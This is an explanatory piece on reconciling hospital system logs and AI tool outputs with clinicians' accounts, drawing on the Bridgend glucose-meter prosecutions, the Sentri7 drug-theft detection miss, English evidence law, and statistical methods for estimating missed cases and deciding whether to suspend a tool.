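Fifteen nurses opened an alert only to clear the screen, and the log wrongly recorded those alerts as read. Another 20 read an alert on a colleague's computer, and the log wrongly recorded those as unread. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, since the log shows that nurses read 100 of the 200 alerts and the observer counted 105. But 35 of the 200 entries are wrong, so the hospital could use this log to estimate how often nurses read alerts but not to discipline a nurse for ignoring one.

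Estimates of time spent can also be too high or too low. Software often infers reading time from the gap between clicks and stops counting after a set idle period. If the limit is five minutes, the log records five minutes for a doctor who studies a scan for eight minutes without clicking, and also for one who clicks once and walks away. A longer limit would reduce the first error but increase the second, so a hospital needs to check each log against the kind of work it describes. Observation can also mislead, since nurses may read more alerts when they know someone is watching.

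### The nurses and the missing glucose readings

In 2012 and 2013, Claire Cahill and Jade Pugh were nurses on a stroke ward at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend. Stroke can disturb the control of diabetes and make patients less likely to recognise the symptoms, so nurses test their blood glucose regularly. The nurse reads the result from a handheld meter and writes it in the paper notes. The meter stores it until someone puts the meter in a dock, which sends the reading to a database called PrecisionWeb and eventually to the patient's electronic record. Abbott made the meters and the database.

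Police compared the paper notes with the database and found handwritten readings for which the database had no entry with even a similar time or value. Prosecutors accused Cahill of inventing readings for six patients and Pugh for four, and charged both with wilful neglect. Three others pleaded guilty. About 70 nurses came under investigation, according to *Misunderstanding IT* (Thimbleby, 2018).

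Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist at Swansea University and an expert witness for the defence, confirmed that the readings were missing but doubted that this showed anything about the nurses. More than 20% of the database's entries carried an error flag. The field for whether anyone had reviewed the entry read "No" for all but two of them. The database also contained 80 more staff numbers than names of nurses.

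Some readings went missing because of a common shortcut. The meter required a patient number but would accept almost anything, so a nurse in a hurry could scan her own badge twice. Thimbleby counted about 700 such tests under 200 staff numbers, a quarter of those in the database. The meter still gave a correct glucose result, but the nurses didn't know that the hospital had set up its system to reject tests with invalid patient numbers and store them in a separate folder until someone corrected them by hand. The system could also reject tests after the hospital's network gave a computer a new address.

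The prosecution had disclosed the contents of this reject folder early in the case, but nobody recognised their importance until the trial began. The trial judge, Crowther, records in *R v Cahill; R v Pugh* (2017) that the hearing then stopped for two days while Thimbleby and Phillip Starling, an investigator at the patient-safety organisation ECRI, examined the folder together. They found 18,546 rejected tests. An earlier export from the main database held 130,978 glucose readings, so if the two files covered the same period and didn't overlap, the system had rejected about one test in eight.

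None of the rejected tests matched the missing readings. This might have helped the prosecution if the folder had been complete, but the two experts concluded that it was not. File names suggested multiple deletions, and some files were empty, which the system's rules forbade. Thimbleby's charts also show an odd pattern over time. Accepted tests rose and fell with the number of patients, with dips in August and on Christmas Day, while rejected tests fell to zero for long periods and then briefly rose to almost double the number of accepted ones.

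A support specialist from Abbott gave part of the explanation. He had visited the hospital in 2013 because PrecisionWeb was running on an underpowered server that needed regular rebooting. During the visit he moved rejected tests back into the main database and then exported data from it. He hadn't known about any investigation and had kept no notes. In court he remembered searching for particular staff numbers, but not which ones or whether he had found them.

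Each test had gone to either the main database, which Crowther compared to a tank, or the reject folder, which he compared to an open pool from which water can evaporate or seep away. Without knowing everything that had been in both, nobody could tell whether a missing reading had never reached the system or had arrived and gone to the reject folder. Evidence of the searches would therefore encourage the jury to draw a conclusion that the data couldn't support. In October 2015 Crowther excluded that evidence under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, as more prejudicial than probative.

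The judge left the prosecution free to continue if it regarded the meters themselves as a complete and accurate record, but that would have been hard to argue. A meter could hold about 2,000 readings, and the database showed that some had performed nearly 5,000 tests. Thimbleby also found that the police had not seized at least two meters that staff had docked on the ward. Thimbleby reports in *Computers make mistakes, lose data and mangle things* that the prosecution offered no evidence and the judge directed the jury to return a not guilty verdict.

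The ruling didn't establish whether the nurses had taken the readings or who had removed data from the reject folder. Thimbleby writes that Abbott's engineer deleted data and corrupted large parts of the database, but the judge found only that the engineer had altered it. Although Thimbleby had worked for the defence, his central finding doesn't depend on his word alone, because Starling agreed that the folder had lost significant amounts of data.

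The nurses who had pleaded guilty received community service or prison sentences. The hospital later used the same database evidence in a disciplinary hearing against another nurse, arguing that such hearings require a lower standard of proof.

A case against a children's nurse at the Evelina London hospital also collapsed over computer records. Prosecutors used reports from electronic drug cabinets to accuse her of taking medicines for her own use. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Tom Wainwright secures acquittal for nurse accused of stealing drugs*, prosecution witnesses could not explain a series of errors in those reports. The account comes from her barrister's chambers, so it gives only the defence's view of how serious the errors were.

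### How much a missing entry can prove

The hospital's argument about standards of proof misses the main difficulty, which is that nobody knew how often the system lost real readings. Suppose that nurses write down 10,000 readings and invent 50 of them. None of the 50 has a database entry, but neither do any real readings that the system lost:

| Share of real readings lost | Real readings missing | Invented readings missing | Chance that a missing reading was invented |
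|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 2% | 199 | 50 | 20% |
| 10% | 995 | 50 | 5% |

If the system lost 0.1% of entries, a missing entry would be good grounds for suspicion, and might satisfy a disciplinary panel that needs only to find an allegation more likely than not. At 2%, four out of five nurses accused over a single missing reading would be innocent. However low its standard of proof, a panel can't know which rate applies unless someone measures the losses.

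Several missing readings from one nurse are hardly stronger evidence against her than one if they all have the same cause. If the system lost 2% of readings at random, the chance of losing nine out of nine would be 0.02⁹, or less than one in a trillion. But the losses in Bridgend weren't random. One undocked meter could hide a whole shift's readings, and a nurse who habitually scanned her own badge could lose all nine because of that habit.

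Thimbleby's first reaction was that if so many nurses had apparently made the same mistake, a fault in the IT was a more likely explanation than 70 separate frauds. The prosecution thought the nurses had colluded. It also argued that because national databases held no reports of similar problems with Abbott's systems, the fault must lie with this hospital's nurses. Thimbleby found published studies of the same problems at other hospitals that used the same devices. Nobody had reported those problems to the databases.

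When the log has no entry for an X-ray, hospitals that use AI have to ask whether a routing rule rejected the film or the log lost the entry.

### The theft software that raised no alarm

At Erlanger Baroness hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, the alarms were incomplete. The hospital uses Sentri7, AI software meant to detect drug theft by staff. Such software looks for discrepancies between records from electronic medicine cabinets and patients' records. HealthDay (2026) reports that around 30 June 2025, colleagues noticed a nurse anaesthetist slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed while on duty. He failed a drug test and lost his job. He later admitted that since March he had been taking fentanyl left over from operations, once or twice a week at first and daily by June.

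The hospital then audited his dispensing records for those four months. According to the Tennessee Board of Nursing's order, the hospital found about five instances in which Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs. It also found inconsistencies between the drugs dispensed and the records of waste, which the board said the software should have flagged. The board added that Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at the hospital.

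Wolters Kluwer, the company behind Sentri7, declined to discuss the case but said it remained "confident in our software". One of its executives, speaking generally, said the software has no learning phase, because the company trains it on nine to twelve months of a new hospital's past data. Terri Vidals, founder of the consultancy Rxpert Solutions, wondered whether the cause was user error. She considered detecting such thefts a basic task for this software and thought there might be "more to that story".

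Nobody has publicly established why the alarms were missing. The software may have failed to recognise the thefts, or someone may have set it up wrongly or given it incomplete data. The board's order settled a case against the nurse, so it isn't a technical investigation of Sentri7. Erlanger declined to comment, and two state agencies said they had no other documents about the apparent failure.

Some thefts may also have left no discrepancy in the records. Even one theft a week for four months makes about 17, far more than the five instances of missing drugs that the audit found, though some of the others may account for the further inconsistencies. If the nurse recorded leftover fentanyl as discarded and then took it, the cabinet's records and the patient's would agree. Neither the software nor an auditor could find the theft by comparing them, but his colleagues could notice because they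 were watching him.

HealthDay also describes a 2022 study in which the software, under an earlier name, searched two years of data from ten hospitals for 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs. It found all of them, from one week to 18 months earlier than people had. The study's main author worked for the company that then owned the software. By the rule of three, 22 successes out of 22 are consistent with a miss rate as high as about 14%. More importantly, the test included only thieves whom people had eventually caught, so verification bias again prevents it from showing how well the software finds thefts that people never discover.

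### Memory has its own faults

People who rely on logs can fairly argue that human accounts are often worse. After a patient dies, a nurse may remember the warning signs as clearer than they were, or sincerely believe that an alert came late when it arrived on time. A log entry written at 08:01 can't be influenced by what happened at noon. A doctor whom a family has accused of ignoring a warning also has a reputation to protect. The Erlanger nurse concealed his thefts for months, and a hospital that relied on his word would not have discovered them.

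The Welsh case supports this reply to some extent. Abbott's engineer had no apparent reason to lie, but he couldn't remember which staff numbers he had searched for. If the database had automatically recorded each of his changes, the experts could have traced the tests he moved, and the court might have learned whether the missing readings were among them.

But sometimes a log conflicts with another record made at the time, rather than with a later memory. The nurses wrote their paper notes at the time, and police doubted the notes because they didn't match the database. Records made at the time can still be wrong, because a person can falsify a note or a machine can lose a reading in transmission. Investigators should therefore ask how each record was made before they use one to discredit the other.

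### What makes a log good evidence

**Synchronised clocks.** Every server, viewer and bedside device should take its time from the same source and record how far its clock has strayed. A single event can have several times, which for the glucose readings included when the test was done and when the database received the result. In one file, Thimbleby found a four-year gap between the two. If a log keeps only one of these times, reviewers can't see the delay.

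**Snapshots of the version and inputs.** The system should store each prediction with the exact values the model used, a record of any that were missing, and an identifier that the software calculates from the model's files. This identifier changes whenever the files do, unlike a typed version number, which can be out of date. If the model runs on a vendor's server, the vendor has to supply the identifier. With these records, an auditor can rerun the prediction and check that the result is the same. Keeping every input takes storage and creates another copy of patients' data to protect.

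The log should be **append-only**. Staff should correct an entry by adding a new one that states who made the change, when and why, while the original stays in place. Under this rule, the engineer in Bridgend could still have restored the rejected tests, but the log would have shown which ones.

**Integrity checks.** One way to reveal tampering is to link the entries with a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes if the data change. The code for entry *n* depends on that entry and on the code before it:

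code *n* = hash(entry *n*, code *n* − 1)

Suppose a day's log has 500 entries, each with a code calculated from that entry and the code before it. If someone later edits entry 40, its code no longer matches, and they must recalculate codes 40 to 500 to hide the change. Someone who controls the server could do that, so the hospital gives the last code of each day to an outside body, which can show that the recalculated code is different.

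This check reveals only changes made after the codes were calculated. Police in the Welsh case digitally signed their evidence, but only after someone had exported it from the database and copied it to a USB stick. Thimbleby points out that the signature could not show whether the data had changed before then. A code also cannot reveal an event that was never logged. To make missing events detectable, the sending device should number its messages and wait for the database to confirm each one. If a detector sends results 1 to 500 and the log holds 497, staff can tell which three are missing. Abbott's meters did not wait for confirmation, so the system did not detect readings that failed to arrive.

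**Independent access.** People who challenge a log need the full original, including rejected and failed entries, not only a selection made by the other side. Starling asked for the whole PrecisionWeb database but at first received a partial export. Police sent the seized meters to Abbott for testing, although an Abbott employee had altered the database. Thimbleby calls this a conflict of interest and argues that independent experts should have tested the meters. He also argues that hospitals should regularly show staff the data collected about them. A nurse could then have learned, years before anyone accused her, that her tests were going to the reject folder.

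A log that meets all five requirements can still be wrong about the patient. If a nurse scans the wrong wristband, the system will record the wrong patient, with a correct timestamp and in a form nobody can alter.

### Where English law stands

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party to prove that a computer was operating properly, and that nobody had used it improperly, before a court could admit a statement from a document the computer had produced. The common-law presumption has applied since Parliament repealed that section.

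The Post Office scandal made the presumption controversial. The Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches, known as sub-postmasters, over shortfalls shown by Horizon, its faulty accounting system. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. The Post Office didn't have to prove that Horizon was reliable, and the sub-postmasters who blamed it couldn't show that it was at fault.

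A defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence, which the other side often holds. In Cardiff, the defence succeeded because it had an expert and the reject folder was discovered in time. Crowther relied on his general power to exclude unfair evidence, and his ruling doesn't mention the presumption. That power remains available whatever happens to the presumption.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, published on 21 January 2025, asked for views on changing the rule. According to the accompanying press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, a change could help defendants challenge computer evidence and oblige whoever supplies it to show that it stands up to scrutiny. But requiring prosecutors to prove that every device works could slow cases, many of which involve thousands of digital documents. The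 ministry also attributes the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a new rule might not have prevented.

The consultation closed in April 2025. In September 2026 the government's website still listed it as a closed call for evidence, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

Even a reform might not cover much of a hospital's log. According to the Expert Witness Institute, the ministry wants any change to apply to evidence that software generates, including AI, but not to evidence that a device merely captures or records. A deterioration score of 27% would clearly count as generated. The time at which a nurse opened the alert looks like recorded evidence, so a court might still presume it correct, even though it could decide whether she was at fault. A missing glucose reading is harder to classify, because the meter records the test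 and other software then accepts or rejects the result.

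## How to reconcile system records with clinicians' reports

When a log and a clinician's report conflict, either could be wrong, because logs lose events and people misremember them. Rather than deciding in advance which to believe, the hospital can list the explanations that fit both accounts and look for a check whose result would depend on which one is true. The lack of an automatic alarm isn't a reason to close the case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

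### Four kinds of conflict

| Conflict | Explanations to separate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The log records that an alert appeared, and the clinician says it didn't | The software sent it but the screen hid it, or she missed or forgot it | Recreate the screen with her role, computer and patient |
| The log shows a normal run, and the clinician says the output was wrong | A wrong input, a model error, a display error or a mistaken clinician | Follow the case from patient to screen and find the first wrong value |
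| Overall measures are stable, and staff say the tool has got worse | A decline in one group, a problem nobody measures, or a few memorable errors | Measure the group that staff describe, using new cases |
| Measures get worse, and staff are content | Errors that staff don't notice, or a change in the patients or the labels | Have the same reviewers judge old and new cases without seeing the dates |

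When a log records an alert that a clinician says never appeared, the log and her report can both be accurate. To check, someone can sign in to a test copy of the software with her role, on the same kind of computer, and open the same patient's record. If no alert appears, the test strongly supports her account. If the alert fills the screen, it probably appeared for her too, although she may not have read it. Other people's responses to alerts on the same device are also evidence. For example, if nurses usually open 60% of alerts but have opened none of the last 12 on one tablet, the tablet may not be displaying them properly. If it were, 12 unopened alerts in a row would happen by chance only about once in 60,000 times.

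A normal run in the log usually means only that the software finished without an error. If a clinician says the output was wrong, investigators check whether the recorded inputs match the patient, whether the model's output follows from those inputs, and whether the screen showed that output. For example, a doctor may reject a high risk score because the patient looks well. If the model used another patient's lactate result, it calculated correctly from a wrong input. If every value is right, investigators need more cases to judge the score.

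Stable averages can hide the decline that staff have noticed. Suppose a pneumothorax detector finds these shares of the real cases:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Portable films from intensive care | 32 of 40 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All other films | 288 of 360 (80%) | 300 of 360 (83%) |
| All films | 320 of 400 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

Misses in intensive care have risen from 8 to 20, while the hospital's overall figure hasn't changed. Auditors can use the complaint to choose which group to examine, but they should test that group on films taken afterwards. The films that prompted the complaint would make performance in the group look worse even if the misses were due to chance. If the new films show no decline in sensitivity, auditors should check for changes that sensitivity doesn't measure, such as results arriving later.

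Suppose the detector's positive predictive value falls from 80% to 60% and nobody on the wards complains. Reviewers can judge 100 old flags and 100 new ones in mixed order. If they confirm about 80 in each group, the labels have probably changed, perhaps because the software that searches radiology reports misreads a new template. If they confirm 80 old flags and 60 new ones, the extra false alarms are real, though rarer disease could cause them without any change in the detector. Auditors should then check whether staff rejected the false alarms or acted on them. Comparing old and new flags this way works for detectors that read images, but not for risk scores whose alerts change care.

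### Methods for investigating one case

Hospitals already investigate harm with methods such as root cause analysis. The more thorough versions establish a timeline, then identify the immediate failures, then the conditions that made them likely, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*. The review also warns that investigators often look for a single cause or stop once they have found a human error.

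The London Protocol, first published in 2004, looks more broadly at what contributes to clinical incidents. In *Systems analysis of clinical incidents*, Vincent, Irving and colleagues describe how they developed its new edition. *From Blame to Learning* summarises its eight levels of contributing factors, which range from the patient to the wider institutions and include information systems and technology as a separate level. Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026), in *After harm involving AI*, propose adapting the protocol to AI. They want investigators to reconstruct how the software, the staff and their surroundings worked together, which needn't involve examining every internal computation.

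In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) adapt the conferences where surgeons review cases that went badly, aiming to learn from them without assigning blame. Their version for AI has five steps: detecting the event, taking a standard report, preserving evidence, holding a multidisciplinary review and tracking the corrective action.

The evidence that these methods work for AI is thin. Johnston and colleagues make their proposal in a short letter without a worked case. Mui and colleagues tried their classification on five illustrative cases, all about unsafe or incomplete medical recommendations and none about a disputed log. Two people who had helped design the framework classified each case in four ways and agreed on all 20 classifications. That is encouraging, but designers should find their own categories easy to apply to clear examples, and Mui and colleagues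 call for prospective evaluation. Even outside AI, *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients* notes doubts about whether root cause analysis prevents events from recurring.

The order below combines steps from these methods, and the combination is untested on AI.

### One case from report to conclusion

Suppose the example hospital's deterioration score puts a patient's risk at 27%, above the 20% threshold. The log records that an alert appeared on the ward nurse's screen at 08:01. The patient goes to intensive care at 13:30, and the nurse says she never got an alert.

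**1. Preserving the records.** Staff copy the logs, including failed and rejected entries, before anyone repairs or updates the system. In the Welsh glucose-meter case, an engineer altered the database and kept no notes. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record of a model's version, inputs and output each time it runs. For images too large to copy, MedLog would store identifiers that let investigators retrieve them later.

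Tools that write text need more than this, because their output can also depend on the prompt, hidden instructions and model settings. A hospital's existing records may be much less detailed. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that UK radiation rules require departments to list each tool's current software version and the year they installed it. If the vendor updated a tool twice that year, staff can't tell from the list which version analysed a particular film.

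**2. The interviewer should take the clinician's account before showing her the log.** If the nurse first reads "alert displayed, 08:01", she may doubt her memory or defend it, and nobody can recover what she originally remembered. The London Protocol has interviewers first ask for the sequence of events as the staff member saw it, and only then compare it with what they know from other sources. The interviewer should ask what was on the screen, not whether the nurse saw the 08:01 alert. Afterwards, the interviewer can show her the log and record any change to her account separately.

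Mui and colleagues separate the clinician's report from the technical reconstruction. The clinician describes the output, what a safe output would have been, what she did and how she noticed the problem. Investigators find the model version and the logs. The London Protocol separates the analysis from disciplinary procedures, because a nurse who expects a hearing has good reason to be careful about what she says. Patients and relatives can add details missing from staff accounts and records. For instance, if there is a dispute about whether an AI scribe recorded a symptom correctly, the patient may remember whether she mentioned it.

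**3. Build one timeline.** Each event needs a source, a time corrected for clock errors and an indication of how certain it is. Sidhu and colleagues describe one approach, which is to mark dates as known, estimated or unknown. The same marks work for times:

| Corrected time | Event | Source | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The model calculates a 27% risk | AI server log | Known |
| 08:01 | The server sends the alert | AI server log | Known |
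| 08:01 | The alert appears on the screen | AI server log | Unknown, because the nurse disputes it |
| About 08:05 | The nurse reads her patient list and sees no alert | Nurse's account | Estimated |
| 08:06 | She opens another patient's record | Ward computer's log, whose clock runs three minutes fast | Known |
| 13:30 | The patient moves to intensive care | Patient's record | Known |

According to the timeline, the nurse was at the computer within minutes of the alert, so her absence can't explain why she didn't see it.

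**4. Rerun the exact model version on the exact inputs.** *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which is about AI agents in general and not hospitals, recommends using the same runtime environment as well as the same model version. It also wants developers to keep a change log for each version and to give investigators secure access where they need it. The result helps to locate the fault:

| Result of the rerun | What to examine next |
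|---|---|
| Matches the log, and the output was wrong | Whether the inputs were right. If they were, the model made the error |
| Differs from the log | The stored version, settings and inputs, and whether the model's output varies by chance |
| Matches the log, but the clinician saw something else | The connection to the screen and the display itself |

The rerun in the nurse's case again gives 27%, so the investigators turn to the screen.

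Text tools often give different answers to the same input. If a doctor reports that an AI scribe invented a symptom, investigators can run the scribe 100 times on the same recording. If the symptom appears in four drafts, the complaint becomes very plausible. If it appears in none, the scribe could still invent it in up to about 3% of runs, so the complaint remains possible. It is unclear how often hospitals could rerun a tool faithfully. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor and document AI in use. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them under realistic conditions.

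**5. Inspect what the screen displayed.** The investigators open the test copy on one of the ward's older computers and find that an update two days earlier moved the alert column past the right-hand edge of its small screen. The software drew the alert, as the log records, but the nurse could not see it without scrolling. Staff must now look up every other alert sent to such a computer since the update, because some of those patients may still need attention.

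**6. Blind adjudication.** Finding the display fault leaves open whether the alert would have helped, so three clinicians from other wards read the patient's record up to 08:00, without the score, the outcome or the reason for the review. Two say they would have examined the patient urgently. Hiding the outcome matters because the need for an urgent examination looks obvious to anyone who knows the patient went to intensive care.

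**7. Record what remains unresolved.** The report should state that nobody can tell whether an earlier examination would have kept this patient out of intensive care. Mui and colleagues would record missing logs, an unknown model version or a failed rerun as limitations of the review and, where relevant, as weaknesses that the hospital must correct. The review can still reach a conclusion about what went wrong and what to change.

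Their classification describes the nurse's case as a chain:

- **Trigger:** an update changed the layout on small screens.
- **Mechanism:** the alert lay outside the visible area.
- **Clinical pathway:** the nurse had no prompt to examine the patient.
- **Corrective action:** move the alert, and check it on every type of ward computer after each update.

Someone must be responsible for completing the corrective action by a deadline. If the investigators had stopped at "nurse did not respond to alert", the hospital might have retrained her and left the column where it was.

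### Adjudicating many discordant cases

Fully investigating every disagreement between an AI system and its users would take too long. For most, it is enough for experts to decide whether the system or the user was right.

More reviewers usually help, but less than one might expect on hard cases. The table shows how often a majority reaches the right answer if the reviewers judge independently:

| Type of film | One reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
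|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Hard | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| Misleading to most reviewers | 40% | 35% | 32% |

On a film that misleads most experts, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong, so CT or another firmer reference standard helps more than two extra radiologists. For clear films, a hospital can save time by having two reviewers read them all and a third read only those on which the first two disagree. The verdicts match those of a three-person majority, and if each reviewer is right 90% of the time, 100 films take about 218 readings instead of 300. Reviewers should record their votes before discussing a case, or the most senior person may decide it for everyone.

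Blinding reviewers means hiding the AI's marks, the original report and anything else that shows whether a finding came from the AI or the radiologist. If reviewers see only films on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed, they know that each film was misread and may look harder for disease than usual. Mixing in films on which the two agreed reduces this problem. Generated text is harder to blind because its style can reveal its source. An auditor can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess which drafts came from the AI. If they are usually right, the blinding has failed.

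Reviewers also need to know which question they are answering. They should see the CT scan taken an hour after the X-ray if they are deciding whether the patient had a pneumothorax, but not if they are deciding whether a radiologist could reasonably have seen it on the X-ray. A panel can answer the second question first and then open the scan.

Fleiss' kappa replaces Cohen's for panels of more than two reviewers. Either figure can obscure which notes reviewers disagree about. The two reviewers who each marked 10 of 100 visit notes as seriously wrong agreed on only 5 of them, so their agreement was 2 × 5 / (10 + 10), or 50%, on bad notes and 2 × 85 / (90 + 90), or 94%, on acceptable ones. A hospital looking for dangerous notes should care mostly about the agreement on bad notes.

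Low agreement often means that the rules are unclear. In Nirujan and colleagues' review, two reviewers decided which full papers to include, and their kappa was only 0.28. The review attributes this to ambiguity in applying the criteria to borderline studies. The reviewers settled their differences by discussion. A clinical panel can do the same, but it should put cases it can't resolve in a separate "uncertain" group and calculate accuracy twice, counting those cases one way and then the other.

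Experts should also sample the cases where the AI and the report agree, because shared false positives and misses would otherwise count as correct. In the invented hospital, the AI and the report agreed on 304 pneumothoraces. Suppose experts recheck 60 of these and find that 3 are skin folds, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. At that rate, about 15 of the 304 would be false, and the detector's positive predictive value would fall from 80% to 76%. The agreed negatives need a larger sample, because shared misses are spread over thousands of films.

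### Capture–recapture: estimating misses on neither list

Capture–recapture estimates how many cases are missing from every list, which adjudication cannot do because it covers only listed cases. Ecologists use the method to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Applying it to the pneumothorax example requires changing one figure, so suppose that matching the logs to the radiologists' final reports finds 60 misses by the AI instead of 12. Clinicians have separately reported 12 misses, 9 of which the matching also found.

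| | Clinicians reported it | Clinicians didn't report it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching found it | 9 | 51 |
| Matching didn't find it | 3 | Unknown |

Matching found 9 of the 12 misses that clinicians reported, or 75%. If it found 75% of all misses, then its 60 cases are 75% of the total:

estimated misses = 60 × 12 / 9 = 80

The two lists contain 63 different cases, so about 17 would be on neither. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 12 reports. Matching found 9 of the 12, but the true share it finds could be from about 43% to 95%, so the total could be between 63 and 140 cases.

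The formula also works only if both lists cover the same films, every entry is a real miss, and staff link the lists correctly. If a mistyped patient number kept staff from matching one of the shared cases, the overlap would fall to 8 and the estimate would rise to 90.

The most doubtful assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that a miss on one list is no more likely than any other miss to be on the other. A film that both the AI and the radiologist misread can't be on the matched list, because its report doesn't mention a pneumothorax. Clinicians are also unlikely to report it, since they rely on the same report. Suppose there are 80 misses that people can find, and a further group that nobody can:

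| Misses that people can find | Misses hidden from everyone | True total | Estimate from the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 80 | 16 | 96 | 80 |
| 80 | 120 | 200 | 80 |

The lists look the same in every row, so they can't be used to detect the hidden group, and the estimate of 80 misses is probably too low. The random audit, which gave an estimate of about 96, could include hidden misses because an expert reread films that nobody had questioned. The gap between the two estimates is by itself only weak evidence that 80 is too low, since the audit's range of 20 to 278 includes 80. The gap also makes little difference to sensitivity, which is 80% with 80 misses and 77% with 96.

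Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If ward doctors reported a miss mainly when the radiologist had overlooked it too, fewer cases would be on both lists. With 3 cases on both, the formula would give 240 misses.

### Latent-class models

Capture–recapture assumes that every listed case is real, but a latent-class model allows for both false alarms and missed cases in each source. It treats the patient's true condition as unknown ("latent") and estimates it from the pattern of agreement between sources.

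Suppose the AI, the radiologist and the emergency doctor each give a yes-or-no answer on every film. Write π for the share of films with a pneumothorax, *s* for each source's sensitivity and *c* for its specificity. The share of films on which all three answer yes is then

P(yes, yes, yes) = π *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃ + (1 − π)(1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)(1 − *c*₃)

The first part covers real cases that all three found, and the second covers false alarms that all three raised. Similar equations describe the other seven patterns. The eight shares must add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: π, three sensitivities and three specificities. Three sources therefore provide exactly enough information to solve the model, provided they tend to be right more often than wrong. Two sources provide only three independent shares for five unknowns, which isn't enough without further assumptions.

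Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the sources err independently once the true condition is known. This is often false for medical images, because a faint pneumothorax is hard for every source to detect. Suppose there are 1,000 real cases, 100 of them too faint for any source to detect, and the AI finds 800 of the other 900. All three sources are negative on the faint films, so the model classes those films as normal. It then estimates the AI's sensitivity at 800 / 900, or 89%, when the true figure is 800 / 1,000, or 80%.

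This wrong model would fit the data perfectly, because it has seven unknowns and the data provide only seven pieces of information, leaving none to check the assumption. Statisticians can include shared errors in the model, but this adds unknowns, and different versions may fit equally well yet give different accuracy estimates. CT scans of a random sample of patients would help far more. Latent-class models are most useful when no good reference standard exists and the sources work in different ways, such as an image, a blood test and a physical examination. They are a poor choice for combining several AI models that learned from similar images.

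### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines cheap labels for every case with expert judgements on a random sample. The cheap labels can come from a language model that reads reports, or from the lists of known misses. The sample shows how far the cheap labels are off on average, and the method corrects the total:

estimated total = cheap count in all cases + (all cases / sampled cases) × (expert count in sample − cheap count in sample)

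In the pneumothorax example, the cheap count is the 63 misses on the two lists. The expert found 3 misses in a random sample of 300 from the 9,600 unflagged films. Suppose 2 of them were already on the lists:

63 + (9,600 / 300) × (3 − 2) = 95

The result is close to the audit's 96, but the range is narrower, at about 64 to 240, because this method counts known misses directly and chance in the sample affects only the unknown ones. If the lists contain two-thirds of all misses, reading 300 films this way is about as informative as reading 900 in an ordinary audit.

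Poor labels can make the estimate less precise. Imagine that a language model marks 192 of the 9,600 films as misses. In the expert's sample of 300, it marks 6 films, of which 2 are real misses, and overlooks a third real miss. The correction subtracts 96 from the model's total, leaving 96, which is again reasonable. But the labels are wrong on 5 films in the sample, while only 3 contain a miss, so the corrected total varies more from sample to sample than an estimate that ignores the labels. More refined versions of the method give the labels less weight when they are this inaccurate.

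The method doesn't require the sources to err independently, as a latent-class model does, or the software's labels to be accurate. It does require correct readings from the expert and a random sample, or one in which the auditor knows each film's chance of selection. The labelling software must also perform the same on sampled films as on the rest, which it may not do if its developers tuned it on the sample. A set of films chosen because the sources disagree can't replace this sample. When the sample contains only one or two unlisted misses, the usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable, and the hospital should use an exact confidence interval or read more films.

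This is the best of the three methods for a hospital that can arrange a few hundred expert readings. Capture–recapture takes almost no extra work if the lists already exist, and is useful as a warning that they are incomplete.

### What to do before the conflict is settled

An investigation can take weeks, and the hospital must decide in the meantime whether to keep the tool running. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* compares reports about AI with reports of suspected drug reactions, which show only a possible link between the drug and the reaction. Assessing the cause properly can prevent a hospital from withdrawing a tool that didn't cause the problem. The article also warns that switching a system off without trying to correct it can harm the work that depends on it.

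One way to weigh these risks is to estimate three quantities for the period of the investigation. Write *p* for the probability that the report has identified a real, recurring fault, *h* for the harm if it has and the tool stays on, and *b* for the benefit lost if the tool is sound and the hospital turns it off. Suspension is the better choice when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*,  or  *p* > *b* / (*b* + *h*)

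If the fault would seriously harm nine patients and suspending the tool over a mistaken report would harm one patient as seriously, the hospital should suspend the tool once it thinks the report is more than 10% likely to be right. If the fault would harm one patient and a mistaken suspension would harm four, it should wait until it is more than 80% sure. Nobody will know these figures exactly, but writing down rough estimates shows whether people disagree about the report or about how much harm each choice could do.

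A single credible report can justify suspension if the possible harm is severe, the fault is likely to recur and nobody later in the process would reliably catch it. One of Mui and colleagues' cases comes close to meeting these conditions. An AI tool followed the label on a pill bottle from outside the clinic, which listed methotrexate as a daily medicine, although the safe schedule was weekly. The patient's medication history was incomplete, and a clinician who accepted the recommendation could have caused severe harm. A pharmacist can confirm such an error in minutes without waiting for an investigation, and the error could recur at the next refill.

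The clinic could suspend the tool only for methotrexate, and keep using it for other drugs, until developers have added a fixed check on how often patients take methotrexate. If a hospital has to withdraw a tool completely, it can often keep the tool running in shadow mode, so that investigators continue to collect cases while clinicians work without its output. The hospital must also make sure staff know that its warnings are off, or they may take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

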